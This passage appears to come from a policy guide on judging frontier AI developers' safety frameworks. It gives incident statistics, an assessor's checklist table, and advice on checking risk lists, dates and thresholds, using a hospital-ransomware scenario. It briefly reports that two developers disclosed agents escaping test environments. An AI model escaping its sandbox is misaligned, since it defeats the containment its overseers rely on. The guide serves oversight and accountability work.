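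Counting serious incidents won't soon show whether following a good framework reduces them. In a hypothetical group of 12 developers, six follow a good framework and six don't. Without the framework, each developer has one serious incident every ten years on average, and following it halves that rate. After five years, the expected totals are 3 incidents among the developers without the framework and 1.5 among those following it. There is still about a 32 percent chance that the developers following the framework would have had at least as many incidents as the others.

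Comparing real companies' scores with their incidents would be harder still. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores in the SaferAI study, and both disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped from test environments. But they also have some of the most capable models, and a company that looks for incidents and reports them will seem worse than one that does neither.

Researchers could get early evidence of whether a monitoring rule works by planting harmful requests before and after a company adopts it and comparing the share the company catches. If that share doesn't rise, the rule is unlikely to prevent much harm. If it does rise, researchers would still need to show that real attackers behave like the testers.

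### A checklist for assessors

An assessor judging a particular developer can ask more specific questions than a study of twelve companies allows. The table covers the stages of the example model's life, but assessors can use it for any frontier model.

| Stage | Ask for | A good answer contains | Signs of a paper exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The laws and frameworks the company applies, and its compute estimate | The full calculation, including later training, with its date | A list of standards and no example of anything the company does because of them |
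| Before training | The safety framework in force on the day training began | Dated thresholds, the safeguards each one requires, and a named person who can stop the run | "May" or "as appropriate" wherever the company would otherwise have to stop |
| Risk identification | The full list of risks, including those the company dropped | A reason for each omission, scenarios specific to the model, and a search for unlisted risks | A copied list, or risks that disappear between versions without a reason |
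| Risk estimation | Methods and results for the gravest risks | The number of attempts, the testers' tools, the uncertainty, and the reasoning from test score to harm | A single score, or one failed attempt offered as proof that the model is safe |
| Internal use | Dates of tests and first staff use, and the incident log | Serious testing before staff use, and near misses with the changes that followed | Tests that finish after months of internal use, or an empty log for a model that acts as an agent |
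| Release | The record of the decision | The evidence, any disagreement, the remaining risk, and what would reverse the decision | Thresholds that changed after the results, or a record written after the launch |
| After release | Monitoring results and later versions of the assessment | Tests showing that safeguards still work, and new risks added to the list | The same assessment after the model has gained new tools |
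| Withdrawal | The plan and the date of its last rehearsal | Who can give the order, how quickly it takes effect, and what customers use instead | A plan that nobody has tried |
| Outside review | The evaluator's terms and report | Who paid, what the evaluator saw, who could edit the findings, and which version they cover | An unnamed evaluator, or a few favourable quotations |

Public readers won't get all of this, and some of it should stay confidential. When material is withheld, the assessor should ask which independent person has seen it. A developer that reports when its auditor read the material and what she concluded has given a much better answer than one that only says it can't share it.

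These requests are ordinary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for evaluations, internal and external oversight, and rules for updates among the features that company policies share. A developer that leaves one out should be able to say why.

The best way to start is to follow one serious risk through all the documents before reading everything about the others. For the hospital group, the obvious choice is a gang using the model to lock a hospital's files. The group should find that scenario in the risk list, then find the threshold for hacking ability, the test result, the safeguard it triggered, the decision to release, and the monitoring afterwards. If the later steps don't cover the scenario, either a document is missing or the work wasn't done, and the group can ask the developer which.

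The group should check the dates at the same time. If the company raised its limit on hacking tasks from 50 to 70 percent four days after the intermediate model solved 60 percent of them, the group should ask who proposed the change, what evidence they had besides that result, and whether the company strengthened its protection of the weights anyway.

An innocent explanation could be that the engineers found answers to some tasks in the training data, so the 60 percent score overstated the model's ability. In that case, the company should have replaced those tasks and repeated the test against the old limit, because raising the limit would weaken the rule without fixing the test.

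The group should examine dropped risks in the same way. If the company listed harmful manipulation in one version but not the next, a good explanation would include new evidence or a change in the product. "We have focused our framework on the most important risks" would only restate that the company dropped it. The group should also check whether the company moved the risk to another policy and whether anybody still tests for it.

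The assessor should also ask the company to name one decision that its framework changed. For example, the company might have delayed a release, removed a tool or paid for another round of testing. It may have no example yet because its models are all far below its thresholds, but it should be able to prove this with test results. A company that has released several frontier models and can't name any such decision probably writes its risk documents after deciding what to do.

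Adding up the answers to get a percentage would be a mistake. A company could provide eight of the nine sets of documents and still have no record of why it released the model. That missing record should matter more to the hospital group than the eight complete sets, because without it nobody can tell whether the tests influenced the decision.
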